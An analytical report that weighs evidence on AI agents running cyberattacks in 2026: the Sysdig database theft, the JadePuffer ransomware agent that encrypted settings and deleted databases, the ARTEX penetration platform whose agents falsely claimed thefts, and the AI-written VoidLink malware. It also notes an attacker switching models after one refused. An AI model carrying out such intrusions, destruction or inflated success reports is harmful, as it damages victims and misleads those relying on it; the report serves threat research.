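Check Point relies here on Michael Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig and described the theft in *AI agent at the wheel* (2026). It took place on 10 May 2026, in four stages:

1. At 18:23, the attacker used a known flaw to enter a server running marimo, a program in which data scientists write and run code. Half a minute later, the attacker began collecting passwords, and found two keys to the victim's cloud account.
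2. At 19:26, the attacker used one of these keys for the first time and fetched a login key stored in the cloud account.
3. At 19:30, the attacker used the login key to enter a gateway machine, through which administrators reach internal systems.
4. By 19:32, the attacker had copied data from an internal database.

Sysdig says the whole attack took under an hour, and Check Point repeats the figure, but these times span 69 minutes. Sysdig may have counted from the end of the first session on the marimo server, at about 18:38, which would give 54 minutes. How the time was spread matters more than the total. After that first session the attacker did nothing visible for 48 minutes, then took less than six minutes to get from the cloud account to the data.

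Clark suggests that the attacker used the pause to move the stolen keys from one set of tools to another, but gives its length as four minutes, which contradicts the 48 minutes in the timeline. Software can pass on a key in seconds, so a 48-minute gap may well mean that a person looked at the results of the first stage before starting the second.

Clark claims only that an agent ran the part of the attack after the break-in, and is most confident about the last two minutes, which took place on the gateway machine. Security magazine omits this qualification and describes the attack as "driven entirely by AI".

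### Telling an agent from a script or a person

A prewritten script can also work through a network in seconds, so speed alone is not evidence of an agent. Clark instead asks whether the commands existed before the session began, and points to four features of the commands.

| What the commands show | Could a script do this? | Could a person do this? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker went straight for valuable tables, though nothing on the gateway machine revealed what the database was for | Only with rules for choosing tables | Yes, after reading a list of the tables |
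| A note in Chinese among the commands means "See what else we can do" | Yes, if its author left the note in | Yes |
| Markers separate the results, and some output stops after 30 or 40 lines | Yes, but it would seldom need them | Yes, but someone reading a screen has little use for the markers |
| Passwords and names from one result turn up in the next command | Yes, with extra programming | Yes |

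The first feature is weaker evidence than Clark suggests. The attacker requested a list of the database's tables eight seconds before copying the first one, so the names could have come from that list rather than from a model's guess. Something still had to read the list and pick the tables worth stealing. The Chinese note and the markers suggest that a model wrote the commands, but it could have written them before the attack.

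The evidence is much stronger when the choices and the speed are considered together. The eight sessions on the gateway machine took 113 seconds and came from six internet addresses. A person could hardly have made those choices that quickly, and a script fast enough to keep up would have struggled to make them. An agent could explain both, but so could a hybrid, in which a conventional program runs the attack and consults a model only at certain points, such as choosing tables. A hybrid would have produced much the same commands with fewer decisions made by the model.

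The FBI gives a similar list of signs in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026): faster decisions, rapid changes to requests that failed, and the use of newly found passwords. (The bureau calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026.) Rapid changes to failed requests are a useful sign because they combine speed with judgement, but a victim can see them only by keeping records of those requests.

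In Sysdig's case, an agent probably chose and executed the steps on the gateway machine. It is unknown who chose the victim, though the attacker may have searched the internet for marimo servers with the flaw. Clark does not describe any mistake the agent had to fix or report what happened to the data. The commands in the post query six named tables, so Sysdig's statement that the attacker took the database's "full contents" may be too broad.

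Sysdig sells software that detects such intrusions, but it published many of the commands, so readers can check its reasoning. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 did not allow this. Clark also draws a modest conclusion: "We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI."

### JadePuffer

Five weeks later, Sysdig published *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), which describes what the company considers the first documented ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. In a ransomware attack, the attacker makes the victim's data unusable and demands money to restore it.

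The agent first entered a server running Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications. It got in through a flaw that had been public for more than a year, according to SC Media. On that server it collected passwords and keys for AI services, copied Langflow's own database and looked for other machines it could reach. It also set up a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

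The main target was a different server, which held a company's databases and the settings its applications depended on. The agent logged in with an administrator's password, took over the settings service and encrypted the settings, 1,342 by its own count. It deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted entire databases.

#### The 31-second correction

The best evidence that an agent was choosing the steps is how it corrected a mistake. The agent created a new administrator account but could not log in. Twelve seconds later it tested two possible explanations at once. After another 19 seconds it deleted the account and rebuilt it by a different method, and 11 seconds after that the login worked.

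A conventional script would have repeated the attempt or stopped, unless its author had foreseen this fault. A person would normally need more than 31 seconds to diagnose the fault and write the 15 lines of code that fixed it. Someone who pasted the error into a chatbot and pasted the answer back might just have managed it in that time, but nobody could keep copying fast enough to produce the more than 600 different pieces of code that Sysdig recorded in a short period.

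Clark gives three other reasons. The code was full of comments explaining why each step was worthwhile, which people seldom write in commands they will use once. This shows that a model wrote the code, but not that the model chose when to run it. The agent also acted on ordinary sentences it found on the Langflow server, in a way that made sense only if something had understood them. An automatic scanner would have ignored them, so this is good evidence that a model was reading the results as they came in.

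The last reason, the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, should not count, because Clark cannot tell whether a model reproduced it from its training data or the attacker supplied it. The address is a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, but it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin.

#### What a person had to supply

Sysdig did not see the attacker's instructions to the agent. It also did not see the agent steal the administrator's password for the main target and does not know where the password came from, which is the largest gap in the claim that the agent ran the attack from start to finish. The attacker may have bought the password or found it in an earlier attack, then given it to the agent along with the server's address. In the freight company's case, that would be like giving the agent the database password at the start, which removes much of the hardest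 work.

Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks an unskilled person was still directing the model (Scholes, 2026, *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*). His evidence is that the attacker had no stored decryption keys and no Bitcoin address for collecting a ransom. The ransom note did contain an address, so Walton presumably doubts that it belonged to the attacker. These failures suggest an inexperienced attacker, but also one who was not checking the agent's work, which makes it less likely that a person was directing the agent closely.

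The attack worked as sabotage but was badly designed for extortion, because the agent's code displayed the encryption key once and did not save it. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. That may be slightly too strong, because the displayed key would normally have gone back to the agent and may survive in the attacker's session record, where the attacker could find it. According to a comment in the code, the agent had backed up the databases before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

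On this evidence, the attacker probably chose the main target, and the agent chose the next steps, carried them out and corrected its own errors. In its comments, the agent explained which databases were most worth deleting, though the attacker may have asked for destruction in general terms. From the break-in onwards, JadePuffer fits the strong reading better than any case in Check Point's report.

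Brandefense (2026), a security company's blog, notes that the whole account comes from one vendor and that no government agency or other independent authority has confirmed it. The Langflow server was probably a decoy, built to attract and record attackers. Clark doesn't say so, but refers to "planted" text and to a "jail" in which the server kept a file the agent had saved. A decoy would explain why Sysdig's record of the commands is so detailed. It would also mean that Sysdig saw the damage to the second server only through the commands and results that passed through the first.

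Later in July, Sysdig reported that JadePuffer had returned to the same Langflow server, so if the server was a decoy, the attacker had still not realised it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, JadePuffer this time brought a program that targets about 180 file types and is made to destroy trained AI models.

### What attackers type into ARTEX

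Sysdig had to infer an agent's decisions from commands, but in the ARTEX case Check Point could read what the attackers had typed. ARTEX is a platform for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find their weaknesses. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user connects it to one from another company. It then gives several agents the tools to plan a test, run it and write up the results.

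A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), and withdrew it on 8 October after reports that criminals were using it. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that the developer denied responsibility for those crimes. Other people had already copied the code, so it stayed in circulation.

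Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose owners had left the full database open to the internet. Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, reports that the attackers typed goals such as stealing cryptocurrency, breaking into gaming accounts or knocking gambling websites offline. Some wanted code-signing certificates, which convince a phone or computer that a program comes from a trusted developer. After setting the goals, the attackers mostly asked how the work was going or whether the agents had broken into a target yet, and occasionally changed the priorities.

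The agents found and exploited the flaws. They got into databases, obtained keys to cloud accounts and gained the ability to run commands on victims' servers. In one case they independently found and carried out a supply chain attack, which means tampering with something a supplier distributes in order to reach the supplier's customers.

In one campaign against cryptocurrency services, agents produced 400,791 messages while working on 292 objectives, with no further instructions from the attacker. That is about 1,370 messages per objective, compared with about five commands per instruction in the Mexican breach. The two ratios measure different things, since agents can also produce messages when they plan or report, but that alone can't explain such a large gap. Check Point's wording implies that a person wrote all 292 objectives. If so, the attacker still did a fair amount of directing at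 the start.

#### How often the agents succeeded

The same campaign produced 230 findings, which are weaknesses the agents reported, and earned nothing. These findings don't give a success rate for the 292 objectives, because one objective can lead to several findings and a reported weakness is not a theft. The agents sometimes took a server's reply that a request had succeeded as proof that they had stolen cryptocurrency. Claude made similar false claims in GTG-1002, but a person reviewed the results before the next stage. In the ARTEX campaign, the agents apparently carried on without anyone correcting them.

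Other attackers got something for their effort, as Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates*. According to the headline of a Russian report on the study, Antipov's (2026) *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ*, they got three useful certificates for 36 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which is a lot of computing even with cheap models.

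The ten databases show directly how some attackers used ARTEX, but these attackers may not be typical, because they had failed to secure their own servers. They may be more likely than careful attackers to leave everything to the agents, and less able to make money from a break-in.

The attacks the FBI lists did far more damage. Attackers using ARTEX took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and some intrusions took under three hours from target selection to privileged access. The FBI also writes that ARTEX needs minimal human involvement once someone has set the objective, but this describes how the platform works and does not show how closely people supervised the South Korean attacks.

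One of the FBI's figures is uncertain. According to its notice of 13 November, a breach affecting customers of ConnectWise, which provides a cloud backup service, "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of their accounts with other services or clients. The Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) carried a version six days later that mentions only "attempted sign-ins". The later wording may be a correction, so the number of successful break-ins could be much smaller.

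#### Who decided what

The attackers set the goals, but the agents may often have picked the victims, because the campaigns were mostly opportunistic. The agents also chose and carried out the next steps. They could adapt when an attempt failed, but were poor at recognising when an apparent success was false. The attackers decided what to do with anything of value.

People also chose the models. Chinese models dominated the ten installations, and DeepSeek's Flash family was the most common. Check Point saw safety rules interrupt the work only when an attacker used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that attacker then switched to more permissive Chinese models. An agent may therefore still need a person to replace its model when the model refuses.

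The cryptocurrency campaign comes very close to the strong reading, since the agents kept working towards the goals without further direction. It is also the clearest example of an almost fully autonomous attack that failed, so autonomy should not be taken as evidence of danger.

### Installations are not attacks

Check Point counted 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and open to the internet at the time of the study. The number of attacks could be lower or higher than either count. Some owners may have installed ARTEX for legitimate testing of an employer's network or to study how it works, and others may never have used it. But a single installation can be used against hundreds of targets, and internet scans miss any installation behind a firewall.

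A later count is more than three times as high. The security company Intezer found 8,427 ARTEX consoles (web pages for controlling the platform) between June and 24 November, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to 900 to 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

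The difference probably comes partly from how the two companies counted. At that rate of growth, Intezer's method would already have found more than 4,000 consoles by 5 November, when Check Point published its count of 2,557. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console counts twice if its owner moves it to another server. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less, and many belonged to researchers and professional testers. The figures are good evidence that interest in ARTEX surged after the publicity about its misuse, but much of that interest may have been curiosity.

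TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports a scan that found more than 1,400 exposed ARTEX installations, at least a tenth of them on servers with other malicious tools. This suggests a stronger link to attackers for at least 140 installations, although professional testers use many of the same tools.

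## Whether AI replaces an attacker's skill

Anyone can download ARTEX and type in a goal, but one attacker gave its agents 292 objectives and earned nothing, so the tool alone was evidently not enough. Check Point nonetheless says the "expertise barrier" between capable attackers and the rest is shrinking, and in its press release it says the barrier is disappearing.

AI could help an experienced attacker write the programs for the freight company intrusion in a day instead of a week. The number of people able to carry out the attack would stay the same, but each could attack more companies. AI could also let someone with no experience write those programs, so that far more people could carry out the attack. Only this second change reduces the skill an attacker needs, and Check Point's best-known evidence, the attack software VoidLink, mostly concerns the first.

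### How one developer made VoidLink

VoidLink is a set of programs for controlling Linux computers after a break-in, especially rented cloud servers. It collects passwords and cloud keys, hides its own files and connections, and behaves more cautiously when it finds security software. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink*, published on 13 January 2026, credited it to "developers" highly skilled in several programming languages and in the inner workings of operating systems. Check Point had seen no infections, and the samples looked unfinished. One add-on, meant to give the attacker administrator privileges, would not have worked.

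A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) told a different story. The developer had left a folder on a server open to the internet. It held source code, plans and files saved automatically by TRAE SOLO, a commercial programming tool with a built-in AI agent from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Check Point used them to reconstruct the work:

1. In late November 2025, the developer gave the agent a text file that probably described the design, along with a small amount of existing code.
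2. The agent wrote a development plan for three teams, with schedules, coding rules and tests. The teams apparently did not exist. The earliest plan is dated 27 November and covers 20 weeks.
3. The agent then wrote the software in stages. Each stage ended with working code, which the developer could test before revising the plan and starting the next.
4. A test report from 4 December shows a working program of more than 88,000 lines.

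The documents presented the work as 30 weeks of engineering, but Check Point's researchers had watched VoidLink grow much faster than that, which made them suspicious. To test their explanation, they gave the recovered plans to the ordinary version of TRAE, and the model produced code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. This is good evidence that the model could do most of the programming once the plans existed. It doesn't show that a novice could have done the same, because the people who repeated the work were professional malware researchers with finished plans.

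Check Point's July summary slightly overstates the case. The dates give about a week, not "under a week", and in January Check Point said only that one person had "likely" directed the work. The line count also makes the achievement look larger than it was, since models tend to write long code. In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing found wordy status messages throughout the program, which professional malware developers would normally remove.

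The project also probably began before that week. Talos, the threat research team at the network company Cisco, found VoidLink victims going back to September 2025, two months before the plans. It believes those attacks used version 1.0 and that the leaked plans describe version 2.0. This fits Check Point's finding that the developer began with existing code. If so, the developer spent the week rewriting a working product, which is much easier than inventing one. The work was still very fast. Talos thinks that without AI, a small team would have struggled to produce VoidLink even in two months.

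Talos also reports that the group using VoidLink did not seem to use AI in its intrusions. Talos could not rule out that the attacks were authorised security exercises.

### What the developer already knew

VoidLink's finished code did contain signs of AI involvement, contrary to Check Point Research's statement in July that "there was nothing in the finished code that gave away AI involvement". Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) came out on 16 January, four days before Check Point revealed how the developer had worked, and put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%. Sysdig pointed to debugging messages in an unusually uniform format and to the placeholder name "John Doe", which is common in text written by models. In a file that Check Point had listed in its first report, Downing found numbered phases in which 5 appears twice and 7 is missing, as can happen when a model writes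 parts of a program in separate conversations. The developer's mistake revealed the timetable and the probable single author, but other researchers could suspect AI without it.

The developer's knowledge is harder to establish. Sysdig saw deep knowledge of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and practical experience of attacks. It concluded that a skilled Chinese-speaking developer had probably supplied the design and used AI to speed up the routine parts.

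Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* gives the model more credit. Elastic, which sells security software, obtained the source code of the component that hides VoidLink inside the kernel. It concluded that someone who understands the concepts but could not write such code alone can now produce it by working back and forth with a model.

The two companies disagree partly because they interpret the Chinese comments in the code differently. Sysdig attributed the comments to a human expert because they are technically precise. Elastic attributed them to a model because many explain things no kernel programmer needs explained. Elastic's interpretation is more convincing, since models write precise technical Chinese too. A model could also have supplied much of the kernel knowledge, which weakens Sysdig's other evidence. Check Point said in March that the developer had deep security knowledge.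 That may therefore be right about security in general, but nobody knows how well this person could program a kernel unaided.

The developer contributed more than a request for malware. Elastic found ten successive versions of a program that hides network connections from one tool that administrators use, along with files built for particular versions of Linux. Someone kept testing the program on real machines, noticing that it failed and asking for another attempt. The developer also knew what such software has to do and had a design to start from. AI replaced months of programming, some of it possibly very specialised, for a person who already knew a good deal about attacks.

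Check Point Research reported in March that users of criminal forums typically ask a model for malware as if typing a query into a search engine, and get unsophisticated results. It added that more capable criminals leave far fewer traces there, so the forums may understate what criminals can do with AI.

### What The Gentlemen use AI for

The Gentlemen is an extortion group that supplies ransomware to affiliates, who break into companies and keep 90% of the ransom. In May 2026, someone leaked part of its internal chats. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) ranked the group second among such operations by published victims, with about 332 in the first five months of the year. *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), a separate analysis by the cybercrime monitoring company KELA, counted 328, or about 10% of all the victims that ransomware groups claimed in that period. Check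 Point's July report therefore understates the group's success when it calls it "an ordinary, mid-tier criminal group". The leaked chats show successful professionals using AI for fairly modest tasks.

The administrator built a control panel in three days with AI and told affiliates to ask a model how FortiGate devices work instead of asking in the chat. A screenshot shows a model's instructions for emailing every user of a company's project-management software. People carried out the intrusions themselves, mostly with standard tools, and divided the work among at least nine accounts. One member scanned for vulnerable firewalls, for example, while another specialised in stolen logins. The published chats contain no evidence that AI explains the group's success.

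Check Point's July report quotes the administrator as warning that "you still need to understand what you are doing", but in the May analysis those words are Check Point's own summary of what the administrator wrote. KELA also says the administrator stressed that AI's output needs understanding and correction, so the meaning is reliable even if the exact wording is not.

The warning is useful evidence because the administrator had just saved a lot of time with AI and had no obvious reason to play down its abilities. But it is one experienced programmer's opinion, and it concerns programming, not break-ins. An experienced programmer notices the faults in a model's code and may underestimate how far a beginner could get by pasting in error messages until the program runs.

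The group's experience also suggests that being good at intrusions doesn't make someone good at using AI. One member proposed renting processors and having a model search hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data for more ways into victims' networks, then admitted, "I have no idea how to do that". The attacker in the Mexican breach had used GPT-4.1 for something similar.

### Three routes to a model

Check Point's July report describes three ways for attackers to get a model:

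- **Commercial services** such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through the attacker's own account or a stolen one.
- **Self-hosted open models**, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.
- **Criminal services** such as WormGPT, which sell access to a model with no restrictions.

Check Point found that attackers most often use commercial models, mainly because these are better and need no special hardware. In a comparison by the developers of RAPTOR, a security research tool, commercial models reliably wrote exploit code that compiled, for about three cents per flaw. The developers marked models run on the user's own machine as "often broken". However, commercial providers can read what attackers type and close their accounts. Stolen logins, such as those Bissa Scanner collected, help by making the activity appear to come from someone else.

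Criminals on forums often discuss hosting their own models, which no provider monitors. They estimated that this would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to twelve months of training. One seller of attack tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". But some of the forum users in Check Point's March digest were still trying models from 2023, so part of their disappointment came from using old models.

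Newer open models may work better, but attackers would still need to pay for the hardware and know how to set it up. The Gentlemen had many victims, yet it apparently only discussed running its own model on stolen data.

Attackers can also use an open model without hosting it themselves, because many companies run open models and sell access to them. Check Point's three routes don't clearly cover this. EvilTokens, the email fraud service, gets its Llama models from one such company, Groq. The Gentlemen's administrator preferred Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, which are available both as downloads and as online services. Attackers who use a hosted open model don't need expensive hardware or an account with Anthropic or OpenAI, but they still depend on a provider, which could cut them off.

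The third route has declined. According to Check Point, buyers found the criminal services technically weak, and most of the remaining users had little skill. A breach of WormGPT then exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers. Many people were therefore willing to pay for criminal AI, but an unrestricted chatbot is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to ask it.

### Kits for people with little skill

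EvilTokens and ATHR avoid that problem by selling a complete fraud scheme, in which the seller has already decided what the model does at each step.

An EvilTokens attack begins with a web page that imitates a company such as Adobe or DocuSign. The page tricks the victim into approving the attacker's access through Microsoft's real login process, including two-factor authentication, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's password. According to Check Point Research, a small Llama model then reads up to 5,000 of the victim's emails in batches of 250 and picks out account numbers, payment deadlines and who reports to whom. A larger Llama model drafts the fraudulent message, and GPT-4o-mini translates stolen emails for buyers who don't read the victim's language. The EvilTokens kit can also put a fake meeting in a colleague's calendar shortly before the request for money arrives.

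Doing this by hand would take hours of reading, a good command of the victim's language and some knowledge of how companies approve payments. Here AI gives a novice part of an expert's ability. Eye Security, which studied two such kits, says one person can now run these attacks on dozens of victims from a single dashboard.

Attackers are using the kits. Cisco Talos cites the security company Sekoia's count of more than 1,000 EvilTokens phishing pages. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw 1,380% more attacks using this login trick in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025.

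That increase is weaker evidence about AI than about phishing kits. The increase is in attempts to get into accounts, while much of the AI in EvilTokens is used after the attacker is in. The login trick doesn't need a language model, and criminals were selling phishing kits to unskilled buyers long before these models existed. In *EvilTokens*, Devendorf (2026) describes an ordinary software product, sold through Telegram, that includes a copy of Outlook for reading stolen mail. Some of the growth would probably have happened even if the product had no AI.

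ATHR does for telephone fraud what EvilTokens does for email. It sends fake security alerts that appear to come from companies such as Google or Coinbase and contain a phone number. When a victim calls, a person or an AI voice agent answers and tries to get their password and verification code. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) says the agent follows a ten-part script, so the attacker doesn't need trained callers. Help Net Security's *AI platform ATHR makes voice phishing a one-person job* describes ATHR as a business one criminal can run alone.

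ATHR costs $4,000 plus 10% of profits. Check Point's 2025 report found sellers asking about $20,000 for telephone systems with a synthetic voice. An ATHR buyer would pay that much only after making $160,000 in profit, so this kind of fraud is now much cheaper to try. The list of features doesn't show how often victims hand over their codes, and the option of using a human caller may mean that the AI can't handle every conversation.

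Both kits automate a single kind of fraud, and the buyer still has to collect and launder the stolen money. The Gentlemen's members discuss this at length in their chats.

### How to measure what AI gives a novice

A controlled study could separate the two meanings of a lower barrier. Researchers would recruit people with no hacking experience, randomly give half of them an AI agent, and have them all attack the same practice network, along with professionals working without AI. The gap between the two novice groups would measure how much AI helped, and the gap between the assisted novices and the professionals would measure the expertise it hadn't replaced. The network would need both neglected and well-maintained machines, since a novice with AI might succeed only against the neglected ones.

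The accounts of VoidLink, The Gentlemen and the kits contain no such comparison. Investigators rarely know what an attacker could do before using AI, or hear about beginners who tried and failed.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, study automated phishing, which they consider well suited to AI. Research like this, on what models can do by themselves, can show whether a product like EvilTokens is feasible. But specialists design the experiments and set up the models, so a good result doesn't mean a beginner could get the same from a chatbot.

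The FortiGate campaign is the closest thing to a test of what AI does for a novice. Its modestly skilled attacker used AI to make considerable progress against neglected networks but usually gave up on well-maintained ones. This was one attacker rather than a controlled study, and today's models are better than those of early 2026. The evidence supports describing the barrier as "compressing steadily" for simple frauds and badly protected targets, but not as "disappearing".

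## How AI-run attacks come to light and how common they are

The FortiGate attacker's failures are public only because the attacker left a server open to the internet. Much of the evidence on AI-run attacks comes from accidents like this, including the evidence for three of the five cases that Check Point Research lists under "AI as a live attack operator".

| Case | Who investigated | What record they had | How AI's role came to light |
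|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | Its own logs of the attackers' use of Claude | Anthropic's monitoring picked up suspicious activity |
| Mexican breach | Gambit, with help from Dragos; Trend Micro separately | Conversations with Claude, attack scripts, AI-written reports | The attacker left servers exposed |
| Bissa Scanner | The DFIR Report | More than 13,000 files, including Claude Code transcripts | The attacker left a server exposed |
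| Database theft | Sysdig | The commands executed during the intrusion, with times | Sysdig inferred it from the commands |
| FortiGate campaign | AWS; the blog Cyber and Ramen | Attack plans, the attacker's programs, a settings file for Claude Code | The attacker left a server exposed |

Check Point credits outside investigators for all five intrusions, so Finkelstein's "We documented intrusions" can only mean that the company described them. It added a comparison of the cases and noticed, for example, that criminal forums now sell ready-made versions of the standing instructions that the Mexican attacker gave Claude Code. Check Point did not publish its own evidence of agents attacking victims until November, with the ARTEX study.

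In Check Point's report, Finkelstein correctly writes that "most" of the cases came to light through the attacker's mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring. But in its case study of the Mexican breach, Check Point attributes all the chapter's cases to attackers' mistakes, which is true of only three of these five. The database theft fits neither explanation, because Sysdig worked from commands executed on the machines under attack. Defenders' own records can therefore sometimes reveal an agent if an analyst studies them closely enough.

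### What stays hidden

Victims often notice an intrusion but not AI's part in it. Companies hire Mandiant, a Google business, to investigate break-ins. In 52% of its 2025 investigations, the victims were the first to find evidence of the intrusion, up from 43% in 2024 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

In its May digest, Check Point Research called the difficulty of recognising AI's role in an attack "structural", because current defences can't tell an AI agent's commands from a skilled person's. Attackers who secure their servers, use stolen AI accounts or run their own models would therefore go uncounted.

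That is somewhat too pessimistic about stolen accounts. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys to AI services, and criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. Anthropic found both, though not quickly. But providers can't monitor models that run on an attacker's own machine, and each provider sees only its own customers. Anthropic would have missed most of the ten ARTEX installations Check Point studied, because they mostly used Chinese models.

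Agents can also expose the attacks they carry out. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* covers an August 2026 study by Gambit in which an attacker had Claude Code change firewall settings at an Australian energy utility. After several failed attempts, Claude uploaded an edited configuration, and the firewall became unreachable. In March, Microsoft had given this kind of accident as a reason for attackers to avoid agents. On other victims' systems, AI left labels and descriptions of its scouting that could reveal an attack.

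Criminal forums don't fill the gap, since the most capable users of AI leave few traces there, as Check Point Research noted in March.

All of this suggests that AI-run attacks are more common than the known cases, but not by how much. If one in ten attackers who use agents left a server open where researchers found it, the three exposed servers in Check Point's list would represent about 30 attackers, but if only one in a thousand did, they would represent about 3,000.

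Publicity skews the picture in the opposite direction, toward attacks that rely heavily on AI. A security company has little reason to publish an intrusion in which AI translated one email, so published cases tend to be the striking ones. Cases found through exposed servers also over-represent careless attackers, as in the ARTEX study. Readers could easily conclude that a typical attacker hands most of the work to an agent, even if few do.

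A larger collection of attackers' mistakes gives a more mixed picture. For Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, researchers collected records of instructions from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Nick Biasini of Talos says in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the attackers had exposed these records by accident. Three of Talos's cases show how hard it is to decide what to count:

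- One attacker mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, after getting in with default or weak passwords. AI was in use across the attacker's servers, but the recovered conversations don't connect it to the mining tools.
- A toolkit called Hephaestus divided attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents. It could go from scouting to lasting access with no human action, and its users broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.
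- In 64 sessions with a Brazilian tester, a model issued more than 500 commands. Some of the evidence suggests that the tester was doing legitimate work for clients.

The first case would count in a survey that asked whether the attacker used AI. If the survey asked whether AI ran the attack, the second case would probably count and the first would not. The third case might not be an attack.

### The search for a denominator

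Measuring how common AI-run attacks are requires a fair sample of intrusions and a single definition of AI use. Several 2026 publications offer part of this. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the company's investigations. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) announces the telecoms company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses accounts that Anthropic banned. Anthropic's September report and Gambit's August study describe selected attackers.

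| Source | Sample | What counts as AI use | Figure on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | More than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 | No set definition; examples include AI-themed bait and malware that uses a victim's AI tools | No percentage |
| Verizon | More than 22,000 confirmed breaches; for AI, 793 attackers who used Claude | Seeking Claude's help with an attack technique | No share of breaches |
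| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned Claude accounts, March 2025 to March 2026 | Using Claude for an attack technique | 67% for writing malware; 6.5% for moving between machines |
| Anthropic, September report | Its most notable cases, December 2025 to August 2026 | Anything from help with code to autonomous attacks | AI executed or orchestrated "a majority" of the cyber operations described |
| Gambit, August study | Three attackers | Building tools, running commands or giving advice | AI executed commands inside victims' networks in one of the three cases |

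#### Investigations of breaches

Mandiant has the best evidence against a wave of AI-run attacks in 2025, because its investigators see ordinary intrusions as well as striking ones. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year "where breaches were the direct result of AI", and that human and systemic failures still cause the vast majority of successful intrusions.

However, that statement is about causes and leaves open who carried out the steps. The FortiGate attacker got in through weak passwords, a human failure, but AI still planned much of what followed. Among the investigations in which Mandiant could tell how attackers got in, software flaws account for 32% and scam phone calls for 11%. A similar figure for AI would be useful, but Mandiant's investigators would often lack the session records needed to produce it. Mandiant's data also ends in December 2025, before almost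 all of the Mexican breach and every later case.

The 31% figure in Verizon's report does not measure how common AI-run attacks are. As Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* correctly explains, it is the share of breaches that began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, with or without AI. The headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) wrongly says that AI-assisted attacks featured in 31% of recent breaches, and the headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* makes much the same error. Verizon's announcement makes this mistake easy by giving the 31% and a remark about AI speeding up attacks in the same sentence.

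Verizon's findings on AI come from a collaboration with Anthropic, so they overlap heavily with the analysis by Guru and colleagues and are not a second source. They also describe what attackers do with AI but don't show how many attackers use it. For instance, theCUBE Research reports that phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network. That share could be the same whether attackers used AI in 1% of break-ins or 90%.

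#### Anthropic's banned accounts

Check Point says, based on Anthropic's analysis, that attackers now use AI less to get into networks and more to work inside them. The summary it links to, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), does report such a shift. From the first half of the year to the second, the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose 8.9%, and its use for phishing fell 8.6%.

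Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware and only 54 used it for lateral movement (going from one machine in a network to others). Guru and colleagues write that attackers were "much less likely" to use models for real-time decisions inside a network, and that the emphasis on the early stages stayed stable over the year. Check Point's statement is therefore right about the direction of the change but misleading about what most attackers were doing.

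The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The risk score combines the threat an attacker poses, the model's contribution and the possible harm, so it doesn't measure how much of an attack AI ran. Guru and colleagues add that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The 6.5% figure for lateral movement isn't a rate of AI-run attacks either. It could overstate the rate because Anthropic counts accounts that used Claude to "assist" with lateral movement, which may include asking for advice. It could also understate the rate, since an agent can break into one server and empty its database without moving to another machine. Eighty percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, but those weren't necessarily all AI-run attacks, because Claude Code is also an ordinary tool for writing programs.

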